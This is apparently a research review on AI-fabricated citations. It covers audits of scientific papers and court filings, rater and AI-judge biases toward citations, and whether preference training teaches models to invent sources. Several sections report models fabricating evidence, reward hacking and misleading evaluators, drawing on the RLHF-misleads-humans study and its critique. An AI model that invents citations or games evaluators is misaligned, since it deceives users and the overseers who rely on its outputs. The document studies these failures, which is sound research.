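Another large audit found a much lower rate. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), an earlier study by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. That is one in 24,000 references, compared with the one in 370 that Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central for August 2025, the worst month in their data. The Lancet audit averaged over several years and checked only references with an identifier, which many invented references may lack. One paper in the audit, on urinary surgery, had 18 fabricated references out of 30.

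Papers as bad as that are rare. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references match nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half match nothing rose by only 0.1. Most of the problem is therefore one or two invented references in an otherwise normal-looking paper, where a reviewer is least likely to notice them. Papers that cite non-existent work also tend to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last-named authors had published 62.1% fewer papers than those on comparable papers.

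Moderators and reviewers catch few non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found that non-existent references were 4.5 times as common in them as in accepted manuscripts. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv end up on the site. When bioRxiv preprints later appeared in journals, 85.3% of their non-existent references were still there.

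Fabricated citations also appear in conference papers. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero found them in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1.1%. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), Denny, Hua and colleagues confirmed 3 fabricated references in the 2025 papers of a leading computing education conference and 17 in its 2026 papers, 2.3% of which were affected.

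### Penalties for authors

Conference organizers and arXiv have begun to punish authors for fabricated references. ICLR, another large AI conference, ran an automatic reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications without further review. arXiv has introduced a one-year ban. Zhao and colleagues also cite the case of a University of Hong Kong professor who resigned as associate dean after a scandal over AI-generated references.

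Penalties like these make false alarms more harmful, and false alarms are hard to avoid when fabrication is rare. Suppose 40 of 10,000 references are fabricated, roughly the arXiv rate, and a checker catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the real ones. It will flag 38 fabricated references and about 100 real ones, so nearly three in four flagged references will be real. The checker's error rates here are hypothetical, but *HALLMARK* notes that ICLR reported a significant number of false alarms. A person therefore has to confirm each case before anyone is penalized.

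### Records of papers that don't exist

Google Scholar lists works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so once a paper with an invented reference is online, the invented title can appear there as an entry with a citation count but no text. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references with such an entry but no matching real publication has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections.

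A careful reader who searches for the title will then find something, as will a chatbot with a search tool. A program that checks references may too. The program Zhao and colleagues used accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so their count would miss a fake that enough authors had copied.

Models don't seem to be repeating one another's inventions much so far. Topaz and colleagues compared the references that models produced for their 50 passages with the fabricated ones printed there. The titles had little in common, and the identifiers matched in only 0.1% of cases. For now, invented references probably spread more through authors, who often copy references from earlier papers without opening the cited works. That could change, because future models will train on papers that contain these references.

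Legal databases have a similar problem. A judge who reprimands a lawyer for citing an invented case may have to name it in the opinion, and each database's publisher then has to decide how to represent the invented case.

### Invented cases in court

A false citation is more likely to come to light in court than in a journal, because the opposing lawyers gain by exposing it. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two lawyers filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A federal judge in Manhattan fined them $5,000 in 2023. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge as writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

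The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that it grew from 149 cases in early June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. The database grew by about three cases a day until mid-December 2025 and about five a day after that.

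Better detection may explain some of this growth, but eDiscovery Today doubts that it explains much, because closer attention should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. We can't calculate a rate from the total, since nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text. Charlotin counts only cases in which a court has dealt with the matter, so inventions that nobody noticed are missing. A few entries also rest on an allegation of AI use that the court didn't confirm.

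Most of the decisions involve people without a lawyer. Both they and the lawyers most often used ordinary chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common error, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

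Counts for Britain vary with what they include. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 confirmed or suspected cases by late October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 alone, including some in which the problem was undisclosed AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one case, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister built an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

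Penalties in the United States range from small fines to the loss of the case:

- A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules with a brief that cited invented authorities, but fined only two of them, $3,000 in all or each. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.
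- A federal judge in New York ended a case over a lawyer's false AI citations. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, the judge then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

Some courts now ask filers to check their citations in advance. UNC Law Library describes a new rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

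## Do human raters and AI judges reward citations they have not checked?

Developers train and rank chatbots partly by having people, or an AI judge, choose the better of two answers. Someone who chooses without opening the sources may favour the answer with more citations, whatever those citations contain. Votes by the general public are consistent with this, but votes by researchers mostly aren't. Some AI judges prefer an answer because of an invented reference, while others mark an answer down for a real one.

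### Votes on search answers

In the spring of 2025, a public website called Search Arena let anyone ask two anonymous chatbots with web search a question and vote for the better answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) published 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from seven weeks of use. The users came from 136 countries, and only about a fifth of their questions asked for a simple fact.

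Answers with more citations tended to win. To see whether the content of the cited pages mattered, Miroyan and colleagues downloaded the pages for a sample of about 800 conversations. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into claims and labeled the page cited for each claim as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Human experts checked some of these labels.

### How votes become coefficients

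The analysis uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of paired contests. It gives every chatbot a strength, β, and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference in strength:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Two equally strong chatbots each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. If one is stronger by 0.4, its chance is 60%. A computer searches for the strengths that make the votes people cast most likely.

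To study citations, the researchers added a term for them:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

Here z is A's lead over B in citations, scaled by how much pairs of answers usually differ, and γ is the weight of that lead in the votes. If the chatbots are equally strong and A leads by one unit in supporting citations, for which γ is 0.285, A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−0.285), or 57.1%. If A instead leads by one unit in irrelevant citations, for which γ is 0.273, its chance is 56.8%.

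| Feature of the answer | Coefficient (γ) | Chance of winning with a lead of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 57% |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | No clear change |

The model scales each kind of citation separately, so a unit isn't a single citation and its size can differ between kinds. If pairs of answers typically differed by four supporting citations but only two irrelevant ones, each irrelevant citation would be associated with a larger advantage than each supporting one. The similar coefficients therefore don't prove that voters valued the two kinds equally, though they do show that irrelevant citations were associated with winning.

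### Why this is only a correlation

In their abstract, Miroyan and colleagues write that user preferences "are influenced by the number of citations". Later they call the analysis "purely correlational", which is more accurate, because nobody showed voters the same answer with different citations. Their statistical model accounts for some chatbots being better than others overall, but answers from the same chatbot also differ in many ways besides their citations.

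Length is the most obvious of these, since a longer answer makes more claims, and each claim can carry a citation of any kind. Length had the largest coefficient, and no adjustment for it appears in the description of the supporting and irrelevant counts. Breadth is another candidate, since a chatbot that reads more pages may write a more useful answer and also cite more sources. The number of citations mattered most for questions that called for analysis, and had no significant effect when people wanted practical guidance such as troubleshooting. That pattern is about as consistent with a preference for breadth as with a preference for citations.

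Some "irrelevant" citations were also less bad than the word suggests. When the researchers looked at examples, they found pages on a related subject and claims that went slightly beyond what the page stated. A voter could reasonably have liked such a claim.

The votes also provide little evidence about fabricated citations, because the researchers dropped samples whose pages they couldn't retrieve, and an invented address would presumably have failed to load. Most of the irrelevant citations therefore linked to real pages and were misgrounded rather than fabricated.

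Another comparison in the same project comes closer to isolating the effect of citations. On a general chat site, the team hid the citations of a Gemini model with search to avoid biasing votes. The model won 143 contests against the version without search, lost 156 and tied 245. On Search Arena, where citations were visible, models with search beat the Gemini version without search by 126 to 90. But the two sites drew different questions, and the opponents on Search Arena were a mixture of models, so the citations may not explain any of the better result.

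Voters also didn't favour the sources with the most established reputations. After allowing for the number of citations, answers that cited social media, community blogs or technical sites did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia slightly worse. This may be because the Wikipedia articles cited in rejected answers were often too broad for the question, or too old for a question about recent events.

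### Researchers vote differently

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar site for questions about scientific literature, where researchers have cast more than 20,000 votes. The two chatbots being compared receive the same excerpts from up to 30 papers, and another model makes the formatting of their answers consistent.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these votes, controlling for length and for how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in their diversity raised it by 1.8 points.

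Diversity here means entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each paper's share of the citations. An answer that cites eight papers once each scores 3. An answer that cites one paper five times and three others once each scores about 1.5. So the researchers tended to prefer answers that drew on more papers and cited each one less often.

A much smaller set of 169 comparisons by 31 raters with doctoral training gave a similar result. These raters also marked answers down when the numbered citations in the text didn't match the list at the end. A reader can spot that mismatch without opening a source, so this isn't evidence that the raters checked whether the papers supported the claims.

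The difference from Search Arena could come from the raters, who knew their fields and could open the cited papers. It could also come from the setup. Hou and colleagues adjusted for length, and SciArena gave both chatbots the same papers, so neither could win by finding better sources. Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment in which both groups of raters judge the same answers.

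*OmniScientist* (2025) reports that even among scholarly raters, the number of citations had "an almost decisive effect on voting" for literature reviews when the difference was large, such as when one review had only five. The raters may have been right to prefer the review with more citations, because a literature review is supposed to cover the literature.

### AI judges and invented references

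The AI judges in most of these studies saw only the two answers, so they couldn't have checked a source. Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena comparisons to four open models, and all four preferred diverse citations more strongly than the human researchers did. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the models and by 1.8 points with the researchers. The models differed on the number of citations. Skywork, the only one trained specifically as a reward model, was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer when its citation count was one standard deviation higher. Llama was 2.1 points less likely, and Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference.

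The idea that fake references can win over a judge goes back to *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compared human and AI judges. According to *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), that paper showed that fabricated citations could make AI judges less accurate.

Ye and colleagues then measured how often an AI judge's verdict changed after they added a made-up citation to one of two answers. Because AI judges are partly random, the researchers also measured how often a judge repeated its verdict when nothing had changed.

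| Judge | Same verdict, nothing changed | Same verdict, fake citation added |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% |

The fake citation clearly changed ChatGPT's verdicts, but it changed GPT-4-Turbo's hardly more often than chance did. Invented web links had less effect than invented books or quotations. However, the measure counts all changed verdicts, including those that went against the answer with the citation. In the examples Ye and colleagues describe, the judge openly praised the answer with the citation, but the table doesn't show how typical those examples are.

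Adding references can also lower an AI judge's score. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tried to raise a small model's score on a popular benchmark by adding references to its answers. One version used genuine references on the general subject, and another used references chosen to fit each answer. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, cut the score by 49% and 48% respectively, often calling the references "unnecessary".

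The judge did resist the references, and Feuer and colleagues conclude that it is robust against this trick. But it still reacted strongly, halving the score because of genuine references. In another of their tests, changing an important fact in each answer lowered the score by only 13%, while a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. GPT-4o-mini seems to have penalized whatever looked out of place, and formal references look out of place in a benchmark with many programming requests. This reading also fits the earlier experiments, in which some models rejected true claims more often when a citation was attached.

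### Judges that reason first

A judge that works through the question before choosing might rely less on an authority's name. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* by adding a statement to ten-option multiple-choice questions in which an authority endorsed a wrong option. The five models lost an average of 11 to 17 points of accuracy, depending on the subject. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same family trained to reason at length.

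| Subject | DeepSeek-V3, without and with the false authority | DeepSeek-R1, without and with the false authority |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60% → 33% | 94% → 91% |
| Chemistry | 51% → 20% | 91% → 78% |
| History | 67% → 49% | 69% → 52% |
| Psychology | 78% → 66% | 82% → 70% |

Reasoning protected R1 in mathematics, where it could usually work out the answer, and somewhat in chemistry. In history and psychology, where answers depend more on recall, R1 lost as much as V3. In one chemistry question, it reached the right answer and then switched to the authority's.

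The same trick had a different effect when the models compared pairs of answers from four preference datasets. Average accuracy rose by 8 points on one dataset and changed by 2 points or less on the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that an expert's name may prompt a model to check an answer more carefully. A simpler possibility is that the added statement looked odd, as the references did to GPT-4o-mini, and made the worse answer easier to reject.

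### The "expert" label

Authority can also come from a label outside the answer. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and told it who had supposedly written each one. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labeled as a human expert's and the second as coming from an unknown source. With the labels swapped and the text unchanged, it chose the first answer 44% of the time. Across both arrangements, it chose the "expert" answer 59% of the time on average.

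The label "human" shifted GPT-4o's choices by 7 points compared with "unknown", less than the 18-point shift for "expert". Answers labelled as written by a language model ranked between those labelled "human" and "unknown". With only 100 pairs, the smaller gaps could be chance, but *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), a larger follow-up, found the same order.

The judges in the 2025 study also had to explain each choice. They wrote about qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned the labels. The judges that Ye and colleagues describe, however, openly praised fake citations. This may be because a citation is part of the answer and a label is not, so a judge can present the citation as a merit. A developer who reads the explanations could therefore notice that judges favor citations without noticing that they favor experts.

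### Can a judge correct itself?

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave judges 500 questions about common misconceptions, each with a plain correct answer and a wrong one that claimed scholarly support. They tested two remedies. In one, they warned the judge before it decided, and in the other, they had the judge check its first verdict for bias and then decide again. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

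| Judge | No help | Warning | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Without help, Gemma did about as well as a coin toss. Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on the same pairs without the false authority, so it may not explain the whole shortfall. But Claude got 99.0% right in a parallel test, also built from misconception questions, in which the wrong answers sounded confident and cited nobody. The questions themselves therefore seem unlikely to have caused most of Claude's errors when the false authority was present.

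The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors, while self-review corrected only 28. In a typical failure, the reviewing model recognized that the citation was invented and the claim was false, but still called its first verdict unbiased because the wrong answer was relevant to the question. Self-review also helped less when the instructions didn't name the kind of bias. Claude reached 80.8% when told only to look for "any systematic bias".

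In this test, only wrong answers had citations. A judge that always rejected the cited answer would have scored 100%, so part of the warning's benefit could come from a general distrust of citations. Such a judge would also reject well-sourced answers, much as GPT-4o-mini did. A fair test would include correct answers with genuine citations and count how many the warned judge rejected.

Wang and colleagues tried similar remedies on their chemistry questions. The false authority cut average accuracy from 55% to 39%. A warning raised it to 53%, a request to reflect on possible bias to 55%, and five worked examples to 51%. Reflection may have done better here because the request came before the verdict, so it worked more like a warning than a review.

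The worked examples helped most on preference data, where they raised accuracy to 78%. The models had scored 65% before anyone added a false authority, so the examples must have improved their judging in general as well as their resistance to authority. The examples also made one model worse at chemistry.

Telling an AI judge to resist appeals to authority doesn't always work. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites research in which these appeals inflated scores despite such instructions in the prompt. In the paper's own example, a judge that could gather evidence confirmed that a database transfer had worked, but still gave it a failing grade because of a false "expert" cue.

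### What a reward learned from votes would pay for

Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula too, with a score r for each answer in place of a strength for each chatbot:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts a reward model's scores until they predict the raters' choices. If raters tend to choose answers with more citations, the model can predict their choices better by scoring answers with more citations higher, even if the raters had other reasons for choosing them. Miroyan and colleagues suggest training reward models on their data, possibly combined with objective checks.

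Suppose a reward model learned exactly the coefficients from Search Arena. An answer's score would rise by 0.285 for one more unit of supporting citations and by 0.273 for one more unit of irrelevant ones. If two answers differed only in which of these units they included, their scores would differ by 0.012, and the reward model would predict that raters prefer the supported answer 50.3% of the time. An assistant would therefore score almost no higher for finding sources that support its claims than for attaching irrelevant ones.

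A reward model that is given only the answer can't look up its references, so it may reward invented references as well as real ones, even when the raters were careful. If researchers open the papers and reject answers with irrelevant citations, their votes reflect those checks, but the reward model can learn only from what is visible in the text, such as the number of citations, their variety and how well the titles seem to fit.

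Rewards can also discourage an assistant from citing many sources. A reward based on the SciArena votes would favour a few varied citations over many, and one based on Skywork's judgements would penalize long lists heavily. An assistant trained on such a reward might cite fewer invented sources but also leave out real ones that readers need. Developers who use AI judges to supply rewards, a practice that Ye and colleagues mention, therefore adopt whatever preference their judge has.

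None of this shows that assistants respond to the incentive. An assistant can learn to add citations only if it sometimes writes answers with extra ones during training and those answers score noticeably higher. On Search Arena, length had a larger coefficient than citations of any kind, so an assistant might learn to write longer answers instead. Even a preference model built entirely on surface features of citations would show only that the incentive exists. To find out whether it leads to fabrication, someone would have to train an assistant on that model and count the fabricated references.

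## Does training on such rewards teach models to fabricate?

It may, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it does. Some rewards favour answers with more citations, regardless of what the citations contain, and assistants invent citations far more often than the base models they came from, but neither fact establishes that the rewards caused the fabrication.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on the measure used in training but does worse at what that measure is meant to track. Here, training would reward answers for looking well sourced, as a stand-in for being well sourced.

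To conclude that such rewards teach models to fabricate, we need evidence that invented citations earn a higher score during training, that the model also invents citations when answering new questions, and that it invents more than it would have if the reward had depended on the citations being real. Without that last comparison, a rise in fabrication could come from something else that changed during training, such as the example answers or a greater readiness to do what users ask.

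### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that preference training can make models more misleading. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training a model on a reward learned from raters' choices.

In Wen and colleagues' main task, a small Llama 2 model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The model had already been trained to imitate human answers and arguments. The researchers then trained it further with one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The researchers also trained a programming model, rewarding it when its program passed the two simplest tests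 for the problem.

People then judged output from before and after this training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each.

| Reward used in training | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|
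| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task, but people approved their output more often. The table covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so the trained versions didn't gain by failing on different questions.

Both versions of the reading model tended to invent evidence. Before the reward training, the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer. Afterwards, evaluators found them more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, the earlier version gave a vague argument about subscription money. The trained version produced what looked like quotations, with named researchers, years and dollar amounts. Wen and colleagues describe these statistics as fabricated. An evaluator commented, "Agree! statement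 and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

This part of the study is based on examples and evaluators' comments. It suggests that the reward made invented evidence more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the model invented evidence more often.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct instead of for seeming correct. Those models improved at the task, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This comes close to testing whether the reward causes fabrication, since the reward is what changed. But the study measured whether people were misled, not how much evidence the models made up.

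### Stories cut off before the answer

Two years later, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reported serious problems in the code behind the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before passing them to the model. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the passage.

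The model therefore had to guess most of the time, and the reward could depend only on how good the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, A or B.

They then fixed one of the three setups, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer Llama whose context window could fit it, and had the model reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed around 50%, which is what guessing would give.

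When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the older model or its instructions as well as on the missing text.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model on purpose, because a real rater with a few minutes can't check a long article either. They added that common training software often shortens inputs, and that they had neither instructed the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. The rater's limited time is a reasonable defence of hiding the story from the reward model, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model being trained, which could still read its source when the rater is hurried. Their paper mentions neither choice and presents the setup as standard practice.

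The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues didn't repair the other reading setup or the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators either. A model that answers 72% of questions correctly could still argue persuasively for its wrong answers.

The experiment's flawed setup makes it a poor guide to how preference training affects reading comprehension, but it may be more informative about citing from memory. A chatbot without a search tool often lacks the information it needs to name a source, and a rater who doesn't open sources can't tell whether the one it names is real. The shortened stories put the model in much the same position. Chandna and colleagues point out that a model in this position can do best by guessing and faking quotations to hide the guess.

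### Nine hundred questions at four stages of training

A more direct test comes from Zain Naboulsi, whose *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* appeared in November 2026. It counts invented citations in checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The main analysis uses twelve, from three families of open models: OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and Tülu 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion. Each family has four checkpoints:

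1. The base model.
2. The model after it has learned to imitate example answers.
3. The model after preference training. These developers used a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.
4. The final release. For the two Tülu families, this follows training on rewards that a program can check.

Each checkpoint answered 900 questions on US federal court cases, science and medicine. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third about real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and a third about works that don't exist. Naboulsi asked every question four ways: alone, with a request for at least two academic citations, with a note that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation, and with a request for a detailed answer of at least three paragraphs. The last version doesn't mention sources, so it helps separate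 the effect of asking for citations from that of asking for more text.

This produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. A program looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases, and an AI judge with web search reviewed the ones the program couldn't confirm. An answer counts as fabricated if any of its citations is invented. An answer that cites nothing counts as honest, even if the model ignored a request for sources.

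Naboulsi published the predictions and the planned analysis before collecting any answers. The plan called for 23 checkpoints, but he collected only 12. After seeing the first results, he added three more from the original list and repeated the analysis with 15.

### What happens when someone asks for sources

Asking post-trained models for citations more than doubled the share of their answers that contained an invented citation. This estimate comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between questions and checkpoints.

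| Checkpoints | Question alone | With a request for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained, of the original twelve | 34.2% | 73.7% |
| Base, of the original twelve | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained, of all fifteen | 35.2% | 74.9% |
| Base, of all fifteen | 11.9% | 10.1% |

When asked for citations, the base models in the original twelve mostly stopped citing anything, which makes them look careful. The fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved more like an assistant. Its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when Naboulsi asked for citations, and he doesn't know why.

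Longer answers explain only part of the effect. The post-trained models fabricated in about 45% of answers when asked for detail, 28 percentage points less than when asked for citations. Questions about works that don't exist were an exception. Across all twelve checkpoints, 68% of answers to these questions contained an invented citation when the models were asked for detail, compared with 61% when they were asked for sources.

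An answer also counts as fabricated if any of its citations is invented, which makes the request look more harmful than it is per citation. If each citation had a 50% chance of being invented, an answer with one citation would count as fabricated half the time and an answer with two would count 75% of the time, although the model would be no less reliable. Among answers that cited anything, the request raised the average number of citations from 1.3 to 2.2.

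Across fifteen checkpoints, the request multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, that figure fell to 2.28. The adjustment doesn't fully separate the effect of giving more citations from that of citing less accurately, because the request itself changed how many citations the models gave.

Adding one sentence that allowed models to admit uncertainty had the opposite effect. Across the twelve checkpoints, the share of answers with an invented citation fell from 55% to 14% on questions about nonexistent works. The share of all answers that cited anything also fell, from 68% to 32%, so the added sentence probably suppressed some real citations too.

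### How far to trust the counts

The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the differences. Naboulsi checked a sample of 150 citations by hand without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 78% of the citations he considered invented, and about one in five of its flags was wrong. He was the only person who checked, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have disagreed with him.

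The databases had also confirmed invented citations as real, including eight of the 20 confirmed citations in the sample. Naboulsi had the judge review 6,852 more confirmed citations, and the figures above include its corrections. Without those corrections, asking for citations raised fabrication in post-trained models from 31.7% to 57.2%, and the gap between asking for citations and asking for detail was 13 points instead of 28.

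Partway through the work, the judge also became more likely to call citations fabricated, and it stayed that way. Naboulsi found no sign that this affected some stages of training more than others. The study did not measure misgrounded citations, because the judge assessed only whether a cited work existed, not whether it supported the claim.

### More citations at every stage

If preference training taught models to fabricate, most of the rise should appear after it begins. The next table combines the three families and all four ways of asking. The last column shows the share of answers with citations that had at least one invented citation, calculated from Naboulsi's counts.

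| Stage | Answers that cite anything | Answers with an invented citation | Citing answers with an invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15% | 7% | 48% |
| After imitation training | 61% | 33% | 53% |
| After preference training | 80% | 47% | 58% |
| Final release | 80% | 47% | 59% |

About two-thirds of the rise came with imitation training. Nobody scores the model's answers at that stage, so there is no reward to hack. The example answers may simply have taught the models to include references, even on subjects where they know of none. Rewards could still have contributed indirectly if the example answers came from another model that had learned the habit through reward training.

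Preference training accounts for the remaining third of the rise, the part that a reward for unchecked citations could explain. The share of answers with citations also rose during this stage, which would be expected if the preferred answers in the training pairs tended to contain more citations. But models might also have cited more because they learned to write fuller answers. The final stage changed almost nothing, which is also consistent with the reward explanation, since a program that checks solutions to mathematics problems does not reward references.

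Post-training mainly made the models cite more often, and had much less effect on how reliable their citations were. Among base-model answers that cited anything, nearly half contained an invented citation. If the final models had cited as often as they did but kept that rate, about 38% of all their answers would still have contained an invented citation, compared with the actual 47%. The rate among citing answers hardly changed between the base model and the final release in two of the three families, going from 62% to 63% for OLMo and staying at 48% for the large Tülu model. Only the small Tülu model became clearly less reliable, with its rate rising from 44% to 65%.

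This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the base models cited so seldom that their answers with citations may come from unusual questions. But they were already unreliable when they did cite, which makes it less plausible that base models cite reliably until training on these rewards leads them to fabricate.

### The prediction about obscure sources

Naboulsi wanted a more specific test, comparing questions about obscure papers with questions about nonexistent ones. A model usually can't recall the first kind of paper any better than the second. If fabrication came only from missing knowledge, he reasoned, models should respond to both kinds of question alike. If training rewarded fabrication, fabrication should rise most steeply for obscure papers, where a real answer exists and the incentive to invent one is strongest.

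Fabrication did not grow clearly faster for obscure works than for well-known ones. Across the twelve checkpoints, the odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast from stage to stage for obscure works, a difference that could easily be chance. With fifteen checkpoints, the ratio was 0.93, so the growth was if anything slower for obscure works. The twelve-checkpoint analysis was too small to settle the matter, with a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had planned for. The fifteen-checkpoint analysis had an 83% chance.

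The result counts against the idea that models learn to fabricate selectively, where they are least likely to know the answer. It is weaker evidence against reward hacking in general, because a reward for any citation gives the model the same incentive on every question and would lead to a broad rise like the one Naboulsi found. Most other explanations also predict a broad rise.

Asking for citations increased invented citations most on questions about well-known works. Across the twelve checkpoints, the share of answers with an invented citation rose from 16% to 45% for well-known works, from 29% to 51% for obscure ones, and from 55% to 61% for nonexistent ones. This may be partly because the request was for "at least two" citations, so a model that correctly named the famous paper still had to come up with another.

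### Signs of invention inside the model

Naboulsi also looked for signs of fabrication in the numbers a model computes as it writes. He used a probe, a small program that learns to use these numbers to sort examples into two groups. A probe's score is the chance that it will rate a random invented citation as more likely to be invented than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

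The first probe learned from about 4,000 true and false statements on general subjects. It distinguished true from false very well in new statements of that kind, scoring 0.947, but it scored 0.434 on citations, no better than chance. A second probe, trained on real and invented citations that the model had produced, scored 0.886 on citations from other questions.

So the model's internal state differs between the two kinds of citation, but not in the same way that it differs between true and false statements in general. That doesn't mean the model knows it is inventing, because the probe may be detecting something else, such as how familiar a combination of names and title words is. Naboulsi did rule out the simpler explanation that the probe was only recognizing questions on which the base model tends to cite. The result comes from a compressed copy of the smallest Tülu model, because he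 couldn't afford to run the large one he had planned to test.

Wen and colleagues had similarly disappointing results with a probe. It was nearly perfect at detecting bad programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but no better than chance on programs from their own reward-trained model. A detector that works on one kind of falsehood may therefore miss another.

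Probes suggest that a model has some information it could use to hold back doubtful citations. If so, a reward might affect whether the model uses that information, but probes can't show which stage of training caused the fabrication.

### A scorer that counts citations

Naboulsi built a simple preference model to test whether a careless reward would favour the models that fabricate more. Its only inputs were four features of an answer: how many citations it had, how well they followed a standard format, how plausible the author names looked, and how plausible the journal names looked. It had no information about whether a citation was real. He trained it on answers from the Tülu models and tested it on pairs of OLMo answers, with one answer in each pair from the base model and the other from the final release.

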